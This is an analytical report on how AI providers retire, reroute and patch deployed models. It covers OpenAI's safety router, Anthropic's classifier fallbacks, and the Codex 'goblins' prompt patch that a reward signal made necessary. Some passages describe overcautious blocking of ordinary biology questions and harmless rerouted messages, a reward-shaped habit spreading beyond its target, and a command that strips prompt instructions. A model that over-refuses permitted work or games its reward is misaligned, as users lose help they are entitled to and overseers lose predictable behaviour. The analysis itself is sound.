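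Google's practice varies most. It announced the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days ahead, but gave only 11 days' notice for a preview model, gemini-3-pro-preview. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, a stable release only 56 days old, and began redirecting requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google did the same with gemini-3.5-flash, redirecting requests to gemini-3.6-flash. It announced the deprecation and redirection together in its release notes, though customers may have received an earlier warning by email.

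A customer who had asked for Gemini 3.7 Flash by name therefore got a different model under the same name. Pinning is supposed to prevent this. Such a switch would also remove a faulty version very quickly, though Google did not describe either change as a response to a fault.

Microsoft gives customers more choice over upgrades. It normally schedules a generally available model to retire 18 months after launch, although some models, including GPT-5.5, have about a year. Customers with standard deployments can choose to upgrade automatically when Microsoft adopts a new default version, upgrade only when the current version retires, or not upgrade at all. If they choose not to upgrade, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Customers who have reserved processing capacity must move their own traffic to a replacement.

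Automatic upgrades can be large. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved regional deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 in regional deployments, so customers could not test it there first. They could test it in Azure's global deployments, where Microsoft aims to offer a replacement about 90 days before a model retires. But a global deployment may process data in other regions, which some customers cannot allow.

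### Faster withdrawal for safety or legal reasons

OpenAI's minimum periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues. A regulator's order to withdraw a model would presumably qualify under either clause. Neither company defines how serious a problem must be or guarantees a day's notice in an emergency. Anthropic and Google have no comparable clause in their deprecation policies, but their customer contracts may give them the same power.

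Neither OpenAI's policy nor Microsoft's cites a case in which the company used its clause. OpenAI more likely shortened the notice for GPT-4o to clear out old models than to address a safety problem, despite the lawsuits over the model and the company's reported doubts about its safety. OpenAI did not give safety as the reason, and it put GPT-4.1 on the same schedule with the same recommended replacement. Three months would also be a slow response to an emergency.

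OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. If OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons, it would need to refuse such arrangements, or those developers could keep using the faulty model.

### An example of exposure after a fault

An invented example shows how much the notice period matters. Customers send a model 10 million API requests a day, and a fault makes one answer in 1,000 harmful. Forty percent of the requests specify the faulty snapshot, and the rest use an alias that points to it.

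The provider discovers the fault on day 0. On day 1 it switches the alias to an earlier version without the fault and notifies the customers pinned to the faulty snapshot. None of them moves until the provider withdraws the snapshot. Requests through the alias receive 6,000 harmful answers before the switch, and requests to the pinned snapshot receive 4,000 a day until it is withdrawn.

| What the provider does after switching the alias | Day the pinned traffic leaves the snapshot | Harmful answers after discovery |
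|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Never | 250,000 by day 61, then 4,000 more each day |
| Withdraws the snapshot after 180 days' notice | 181 | 730,000 |
| Withdraws it after 60 days' notice | 61 | 250,000 |
| Withdraws it after three days' notice | 4 | 22,000 |
| Redirects the snapshot's name on day 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

If *p* is the pinned share of traffic and *T* is the day on which that traffic leaves the snapshot, the number of harmful answers is 10,000 × (1 − *p* + *pT*). If 40 percent of traffic is pinned and customers get 60 days' notice, pinned customers receive almost 98 percent of the harmful answers. If only 10 percent were pinned, the total would fall from about 250,000 to about 70,000.

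Some customers move before the deadline. If the pinned traffic moved away at a steady rate during the 60 days, the total would be 130,000 harmful answers, still almost six times as many as under emergency withdrawal. These figures exclude harm done before day 0, which is the same in every case but may be large if the fault went unnoticed for weeks.

Emergency withdrawal also blocks requests that would have received harmless answers. If a quarter of the pinned traffic misses the three-day deadline, one million requests a day will fail, although only about 1,000 of them would have received a harmful answer. That many failures would not be justified if the model's fault were praising users too much, but the provider might reasonably accept them if the model were giving wrong doses of medicine.

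Redirecting the name avoids failed requests, but customers' software receives answers from a version they may never have tested. A program that expects answers in a particular format could break, or keep working with subtly different results. The provider could reduce this risk by redirecting traffic to an earlier snapshot that many of the same customers had used. It could also phone the largest pinned customers on day 0. If a few companies send most of the pinned requests, persuading them to switch would remove most of the exposure without breaking anyone's product.

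### Changes without a new name

Pinning doesn't freeze everything that affects an answer. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a bug in the software that prepares images for the model. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI said that some results might improve and that customers didn't need to do anything. In September it fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol, but this time it advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

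Customers usually want such fixes, but unwanted changes can reach them the same way. In August 2025, serving bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse although customers had not switched versions. Microsoft promises more on this point than the other three providers do in their deprecation policies, saying that a generally available model's weights are fixed and that security patches to the software running it do not affect its outputs. Customers have to test that promise themselves. OpenAI advises comparing both models' answers before a planned migration, but customers won't know to run that comparison when a change is unannounced.

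Two versions are easiest to compare when both are available. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between the two. The researchers could attribute the difference to the version because OpenAI had given each one a dated name.

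ChatGPT users can't choose between dated model names, so researchers have to repeat their questions over time and look for differences. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2026) did this around the US midterm elections of November 2026. It recruited people in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). 160 people took part before the vote, and 167 took part between 11 and 14 November, about a week after it.

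Participants installed a browser extension that sent a set of political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers measure how much its answers vary by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told whether it was personalised.

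The clearest changes were in the advice on voting:

| Measure | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that named a better candidate | 2 of 576 (0.3 percent) | 34 of 616 (5.5 percent) |
| Voting-advice questions answered with a citation to Democracy Works | 78 percent | None |
| Average length of voting-advice answers | 506 words | 377 words |
| Average distance of voting-advice answers from neutral | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |

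Democracy Works is a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, and OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to its data for the election. Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats. Seventeen recommendations appeared with memory on and 17 with it off.

Across all the questions, the average distance of ChatGPT's answers from neutral fell from 0.71 to 0.66 points, and the slant on a repeated set of news questions hardly changed. The answers did not become more partisan in general, which makes it less likely that the judges or the mix of participants caused the change in voting advice.

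The change in the wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Participants asked whom they should vote for before the election and whom they should have voted for afterwards. Princeton CITP says it cannot tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. It also cannot show that losing the Democracy Works citations caused the recommendations, and it describes its analysis as preliminary.

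According to its changelog, OpenAI updated chat-latest on 7 October and did not update it again until 24 November. If the first round of questions also fell between those dates, the main model for paying ChatGPT users probably stayed the same. The difference would then have come from ChatGPT's instructions, its sources or the questions themselves. Researchers could narrow down the cause by sending both wordings to a pinned API snapshot, without OpenAI's election settings. If the snapshot also recommended candidates more often when asked in the past tense, the new wording could explain at least part of the change.

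## Sending sensitive conversations to a different model

API customers can pin a model version, but ChatGPT users have less control over which model answers them. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router rule that could override a user's choice of model for a single message. If ChatGPT detected that a conversation had become sensitive, a different model wrote the next answer.

### The plan and the first tests

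On 2 September, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected" (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

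In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had started. He said the router decides message by message and may temporarily switch to "a reasoning model or GPT-5" in the middle of a chat.

Suppose a subscriber is using GPT-4o to plan dinner and then writes that she can't see the point of going on. The router sends that message and the conversation so far to the second model, which answers with care and suggests a helpline. If she then asks about dinner again, GPT-4o replies, with the second model's answer now in the history. But if she writes only "ok, thanks", the detector has to take the earlier messages into account, or the router will switch back to GPT-4o while she may still be in danger.

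OpenAI did not explain which signs the detector looked for, how certain it had to be before switching, or how often it was wrong.

### What users found in the traffic

Users noticed the switching before Turley confirmed it. On 27 September, someone posted on X that ChatGPT was silently passing messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not announced. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and the technical data that came with them. One field showed that an "autoswitcher" was on, and another named the model that answered.

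Many of the rerouted messages contained no sign of distress. In one, the user told the chatbot, which they called Nexus, "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus". Another asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model. Lex also found that GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the router sent a similar request, "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded that the router was reacting to any sign of a personal relationship with the chatbot.

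The evidence is good enough to show that the router sometimes switched models on harmless messages. The Decoder reported that other users had seen similar results, and described a second label, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to appear when a message might be asking for something illegal. The evidence about what triggered the switch is much weaker. Lex selected exchanges that had been rerouted and classified them afterwards with the help of a language model, so the analysis doesn't show how many affectionate messages stayed with the chosen model. The paired requests differed in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in a conversation.

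It is also unclear from the label whether the model was trained separately or is the ordinary GPT-5 with a stricter system prompt. OpenAI uses "chat" in its API names for the fast Instant models, as in gpt-5.1-chat-latest, so some of these messages may have gone to a model that does not reason before answering. That would fit Turley's statement but not the 2 September plan.

### Acute distress or any emotional topic

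Lex accused OpenAI of announcing a narrow trigger and applying a broad one. OpenAI's wording did change between its three descriptions of the system:

| Date in 2025 | Stated trigger | Model that receives the message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Some sensitive conversations, "like when our system detects signs of acute distress" | A reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking |
| 28 September | Conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics" | A reasoning model or GPT-5 |
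| 3 October | Sensitive parts of conversations, "such as those showing signs of acute distress" | GPT-5 Instant |

OpenAI's first and last descriptions both give acute distress as the only example of what triggers the switch. OpenAI never promised to limit the switch to people in crisis, but a reader would reasonably have expected other triggers to be comparably serious. The September statement covers far more, since a message about a wedding or a dead pet touches on an emotional topic but isn't necessarily a sign of acute distress.

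### The objections and OpenAI's reply

The loudest objections came from subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o in August and now found GPT-5 answering some of their messages. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reported that adults complained OpenAI was treating them like children. OpenAI encouraged that impression by releasing parental controls on 29 September, the day after Turley's statement. Lex pointed out that Altman had written on 16 September that OpenAI should treat adult users like adults.

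Lex's other objection was that subscribers who picked one model were silently given another without their consent, which Lex argued could count as a deceptive practice under Australian consumer law. That was one user's legal opinion, and OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would override the choice of model. But users could not tell from the announcement whether a particular answer came from another model. Lex also objected to what the switch implied. OpenAI's main public explanation was acute distress, so anyone who was rerouted might conclude that ChatGPT had classed them as a potential crisis case.

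Turley replied that the system was meant to handle sensitive topics with extra care, that it resembled the existing routing of difficult questions, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Asking helps only users who already suspect a switch, and even they may be misled. If the router handles their question separately, it may choose a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply, and that model may truthfully give its own name. Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it would have avoided this problem.

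Telling users that ChatGPT has moved them to a safety model could embarrass or alarm those in distress, and some would try to rephrase their messages to avoid the switch. These are reasons to tell users less, but OpenAI did not give them in its statement. A neutral label with the model's name would have answered much of the objection without mentioning safety.

### The October retraining

On 3 October, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to help. OpenAI said the model now handled sensitive conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking and would answer faster, so it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when people were using a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, the setting that picks a model automatically. It had been sending them to reasoning models for between 6 and 31 days, depending on when after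 2 September the tests began.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, claimed a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI estimated that range from real ChatGPT traffic. It also had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o, and ran automated tests of the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

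| Area | Estimated fall in undesired responses in ChatGPT traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% and 97% |

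The new model was better on all three measures, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In the automated tests on severe symptoms, unacceptable answers fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39 percent in the same area. Some of the difference may come from the baseline, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August GPT-5. The conversations and graders also differed.

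Language models graded the automated tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore likely to score low, and a different model would probably have done better on those cases even without much general improvement. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

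The clinicians are a better check on whether the answers were appropriate, but they agreed about a response only 71 to 77 percent of the time. They also belonged to a group of more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI, for example by writing ideal responses, so some may have rated a model they had helped to shape.

The traffic estimates come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only relative reductions. A 65 percent reduction could mean a drop from 20 bad responses in 100 to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's system for finding rare conversations, which OpenAI says must allow some false positives to find enough real cases.

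Retraining may have made the model slightly less reliable on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Chance may explain part of these changes, but a router rule could not have affected the model's factual answers, because it does not change the weights.

### How much came from routing

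The clinicians' ratings and the automated tests compare models without a router, so they measure the effect of retraining. The traffic estimates are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish separate results for routing. It credited the new version of GPT-5 with the reductions for severe symptoms and emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, it credited both the new model and "additional safeguards", and in the same post it listed rerouting among its recent changes.

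Routing can have helped people already using GPT-5 Instant very little after 3 October, because it sent their messages to the same model. Their improvement came almost entirely from retraining. Routing may have helped them more in September. If GPT-5 Thinking was already as good on these questions as the October model, sending it distressed users' messages would have given them much of the same benefit a little earlier, as long as the detector recognised those messages.

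Routing mattered most to people who kept choosing GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI had not corrected. The clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on difficult conversations. Assuming the router caught 95 percent of comparable messages, these users would have received 37 to 49 percent fewer undesired answers, with no protection on the messages it missed. OpenAI could have measured the effect by leaving routing off for a random sample of traffic, but withholding a safeguard from people in distress would be hard to justify. Replaying old conversations through both models would be safer, if privacy rules allowed it.

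### Why most reroutes can be wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when the messages it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose that 0.05 percent of messages need rerouting, and that the detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would then flag about 21 messages wrongly for each one it flags correctly. The three percentages are assumptions, although 0.05 percent matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

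Out of one million messages, 500 need rerouting. The detector catches 475 of them and misses 25. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,500 messages, or 9,995. The router therefore reroutes 10,470 messages, of which only 475, about 4.5 percent, needed rerouting.

If *b* is the share of messages that need rerouting, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then the share of reroutes that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Because *b* is so small, *f* has far more influence than *s*. Raising *s* from 95 to 100 percent would increase the share of correct reroutes only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent. Reducing *f* has a much larger effect:

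| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Mistaken reroutes per million messages | Share of reroutes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 83% |

This could explain why users were able to share so many harmless messages that had been rerouted. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates, so they may differ from these. If OpenAI designed the router to detect emotional topics in general, it would not have considered many of those switches errors.

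Even a low error rate per message can mean frequent mistakes for each user. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, has an 18 percent chance of at least one mistaken switch that day. In practice, the mistakes would more often affect people who write emotionally or talk to the chatbot as a companion, who are also the most likely to notice a change of tone.

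A 4.5 percent success rate means 21 mistaken reroutes for every correct one, so routing is worthwhile if a correct reroute does more than 21 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. That seems likely when someone is planning suicide, as long as the second model is better and a mistaken switch only makes the reply slower or cooler. It is much less likely when the detector has found only affection. Repeated mistakes can also do harm that this calculation leaves out, because users who feel watched may stop mentioning how they feel, which leaves the detector with less evidence.

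Failing to detect a sensitive message does more harm if the user's chosen model is unsafe. A deluded GPT-4o user can be left with a chatbot that agrees with him, while a GPT-5 user is left with a model that, after retraining, usually responds well. A provider that has improved its default model can therefore set the detector to flag fewer messages.

### What OpenAI withdrew in December

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. The entry in the *ChatGPT release notes* mentions only "automatic model switching for reasoning" and gives the purpose as more choice for users.

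Cost and speed were probably reasons too. The Decoder, citing a WIRED report, wrote that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had also increased the use of expensive models. Shortly after GPT-5's launch, Altman said the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent.

OpenAI originally planned to send distressed ChatGPT users to reasoning models, but on 3 October it replaced those models with GPT-5 Instant for this purpose. The December change therefore probably moved distressed free users from one Instant model to a newer one, although The Decoder and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* both reported that it also stopped ChatGPT from sending distressed users to reasoning models. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant handled such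 conversations better.

OpenAI's own scores mostly support this. The table below is from the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. A score of 1 means the model never produced an answer that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Area | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.684 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
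| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.963 |

A fixed routing rule can become unsafe when new models are released. In September, OpenAI chose reasoning models for sensitive conversations because they were safer. But in GPT-5.1, released in November, the reasoning version did much worse than the Instant version on mental health and emotional reliance. If the September rule had still been in force, it would have sent some distressed users to the weaker model. Users who selected GPT-5.1 Thinking by hand still got it, because the October rule covered only Auto and non-reasoning models.

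The October improvement also appears not to have lasted. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the retrained GPT-5 Instant, which had scored 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance, on both measures. OpenAI acknowledged the decline, though it also says that results vary somewhat between repeated tests. The provider has to train each new model in the behaviour again and test for it.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router in December. OpenAI has not said whether it continued to reroute their sensitive messages. In March 2026 it let paying users turn off automatic switching between Instant and Thinking, again without mentioning safety. It had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the month before, which eliminated the main reason for overriding a user's choice of model.

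By May, OpenAI was describing a different approach. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the default model handles the conversation itself, using "safety summaries". A separate model writes these short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. This addresses a weakness of judging messages one at a time, since a request that looks harmless can mean something else if the user talked about suicide the day before.

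In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error can affect later conversations as well as the current one. The post does not mention rerouting.

### When Anthropic's models use a fallback

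OpenAI's router was supposed to send vulnerable people to a model that would answer them better. Anthropic also reroutes some requests made to its recent models, but it sends potentially dangerous technical requests to a fallback model that is less capable of helping with them. None of the categories Anthropic lists concerns emotional distress.

Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request. They examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, give these rules for its apps:

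| Chosen model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Development of frontier language models | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Dual-use biology means work, such as virology or toxicology, that could contribute to medicine or weapons. The category for language models is narrow and covers tasks such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips.

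Anthropic discloses far more to the user than OpenAI did in 2025. It shows a notice when the model changes and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. The switch also lasts longer than OpenAI's did, because Claude stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A user who switches back may trigger the classifier again if the flagged request is still in the history.

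Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that produced many false positives. They blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic was willing to frustrate biology students to reduce the risk that someone would use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon.

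About two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, retrained it and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. It updated its own apps and API platform on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms to follow. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard became weaker.

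API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, because by default they get a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that the fallback setting must be in every request, including those from retry buttons and from agents working in parallel. Customers also have to tell their own users about the switch. If the classifier acts before any text appears, the stream begins with the fallback model's answer. The response's usage record shows which model wrote it.

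Researchers who tested Fable 5 at launch had the same difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded model switches in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone who did not search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

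## The instruction that stopped Codex mentioning goblins

Like rerouting, a prompt patch does not repair the faulty model. OpenAI documented a harmless example in April 2026. Its new model, GPT-5.5, kept putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, so the company added a sentence to the developer prompt of its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention them. The habit came from training for a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

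### How the habit spread

Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, though it may have started earlier, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI was checking GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

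The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, and staff investigated again. This time they found that most mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which implies that its responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

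The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but the part OpenAI published doesn't mention any creatures. Staff therefore looked at the reinforcement learning. They used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it scored the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI did not say how much higher, but even a small advantage can matter because training applies it many times.

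The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other responses. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights for every style, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

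The pattern was less even in real conversations. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites an OpenAI chart showing that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 percent under the Nerdy personality, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and only 64 percent under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures need not match OpenAI's transfer test, because they compare two released models in everyday use, while the test followed one model through training. The falls suggest that an instruction to be businesslike can suppress the habit without naming it.

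### How reused answers keep a habit going

A model can also pick up a habit through fine-tuning, because earlier models wrote some of the example answers. OpenAI described a loop in which training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become fine-tuning examples. A model trained on those examples uses the word even more readily.

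Removing the reward may not be enough, because the answers it favored can remain in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and that the reward makes such an answer 1.5 times as likely as any other to enter the next round of training data. If each new model reproduces the rate in its data, about 7.5 answers in 1,000 will mention a goblin after five rounds. If the provider then removes the reward, the rate stays at about 7.5. Deleting nine in ten of the goblin answers from the data would bring it below one in 1,000.

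OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the habit had reached the data, but not how much of GPT-5.5's behaviour came from those examples. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a version without them, and it did not report doing so.

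### Why the repairs missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality on 17 March, twelve days after releasing GPT-5.4, and moved its users to the default. In its release notes, OpenAI said this was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and did not mention goblins. Goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI's chart shows the drop, but its text doesn't give a figure. If Nerdy users' new answers mentioned goblins as often as everyone else's, total mentions should have fallen by about 66 percent.

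For the other two repairs, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. It did not say when it made either change. Both could affect only models that it trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April, 37 days after withdrawing Nerdy, the personality that had produced the habit of mentioning goblins. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

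A rollback would have been a poor remedy because GPT-5.4 had the same habit, as did earlier models back to at least GPT-5.1, and users would have lost a more capable model. OpenAI could have held GPT-5.5 back for more training, but that would have been a drastic way to remove a harmless quirk.

The first mitigation, withdrawing Nerdy, came about four months after GPT-5.1 launched, but it is unclear how long the full repair took. OpenAI's newest model still had the fault when the company published its explanation on 29 April, and the explanation doesn't name the first model trained without the reward. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default on 5 May. The release notes for that model and for its updates of 28 May and 24 June describe changes in style but do not mention creatures.

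### The sentence in the developer prompt

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added the instruction "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It made an exception only for creatures that were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, so a programmer building a database for a zoo could still get help. The creatures named are those OpenAI reported as verbal tics. Frogs are not named, but the general ban covers them.

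Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) reproduces a report by Ars Technica, which found the goblin instruction twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5. The same file's instructions for earlier models did not contain it. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, one copy follows a line about matching the tone of the final answer to the model's personality, and the other follows a ban on certain platitudes. A French account, *GPT-5.5 s'est mis à parler de gobelins*, reports four copies in the code. OpenAI has not explained the repetition. Its engineers may have thought one mention was too weak in such a long prompt, or the repetition may have been accidental.

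The patch covered only Codex. OpenClaw, a separate tool for delegating tasks to AI agents, supplies its own prompt, so OpenAI's instruction never reached agents running there. Some of the first users to notice the goblins were running GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*. One wrote that the model "can't stop speaking of bugs as 'gremlins' and 'goblins'". Barron Roth, a Google employee, found in his logs that one of his OpenClaw agents had used "goblin" several times in a single day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction, Gizmodo reported.

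Codex users could also remove the patch with a command that OpenAI published as a way to "let the creatures run free". It copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. Codex already let people supply their own instructions, so the command only saved them the work of finding the lines.

A user could delete other lines in the same way. The instructions for GPT-5.5 also forbid certain destructive commands, which can discard a programmer's unsaved changes, unless the user has clearly asked for them. Someone who removes that line mostly risks their own work. But if a patch protects other people, such as an instruction not to attack outside computers, the provider also needs a check on its own servers, because the user controls the file.

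### Whether the patch worked

OpenAI has not published a measurement of how well the instruction worked. It wrote only that it had added the instruction to mitigate the habit.

The closest thing to an independent test is an informal one described in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In about an hour of testing through the API, each of five GPT models answered each short question ten times with no system prompt and then ten times with the Codex prompt. One question asked for a creature beginning with G, and another for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". The table shows how many of the ten answers were "goblin".

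| Model | Creature, no prompt | Creature, Codex prompt | Favourite word, no prompt | Favourite word, Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" to either question. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the five models for which OpenAI had written the instruction, and the test didn't detect the fault at all, so it can't show whether the instruction made a difference. Questions that call for one-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, and ten attempts are too few to catch an uncommon habit.

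When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 chose "bad" all ten times without the Codex prompt and "good" all ten times with it. But the test compared the entire prompt, which is thousands of words long, with no prompt at all, so the sentence about goblins may have had little to do with the change.

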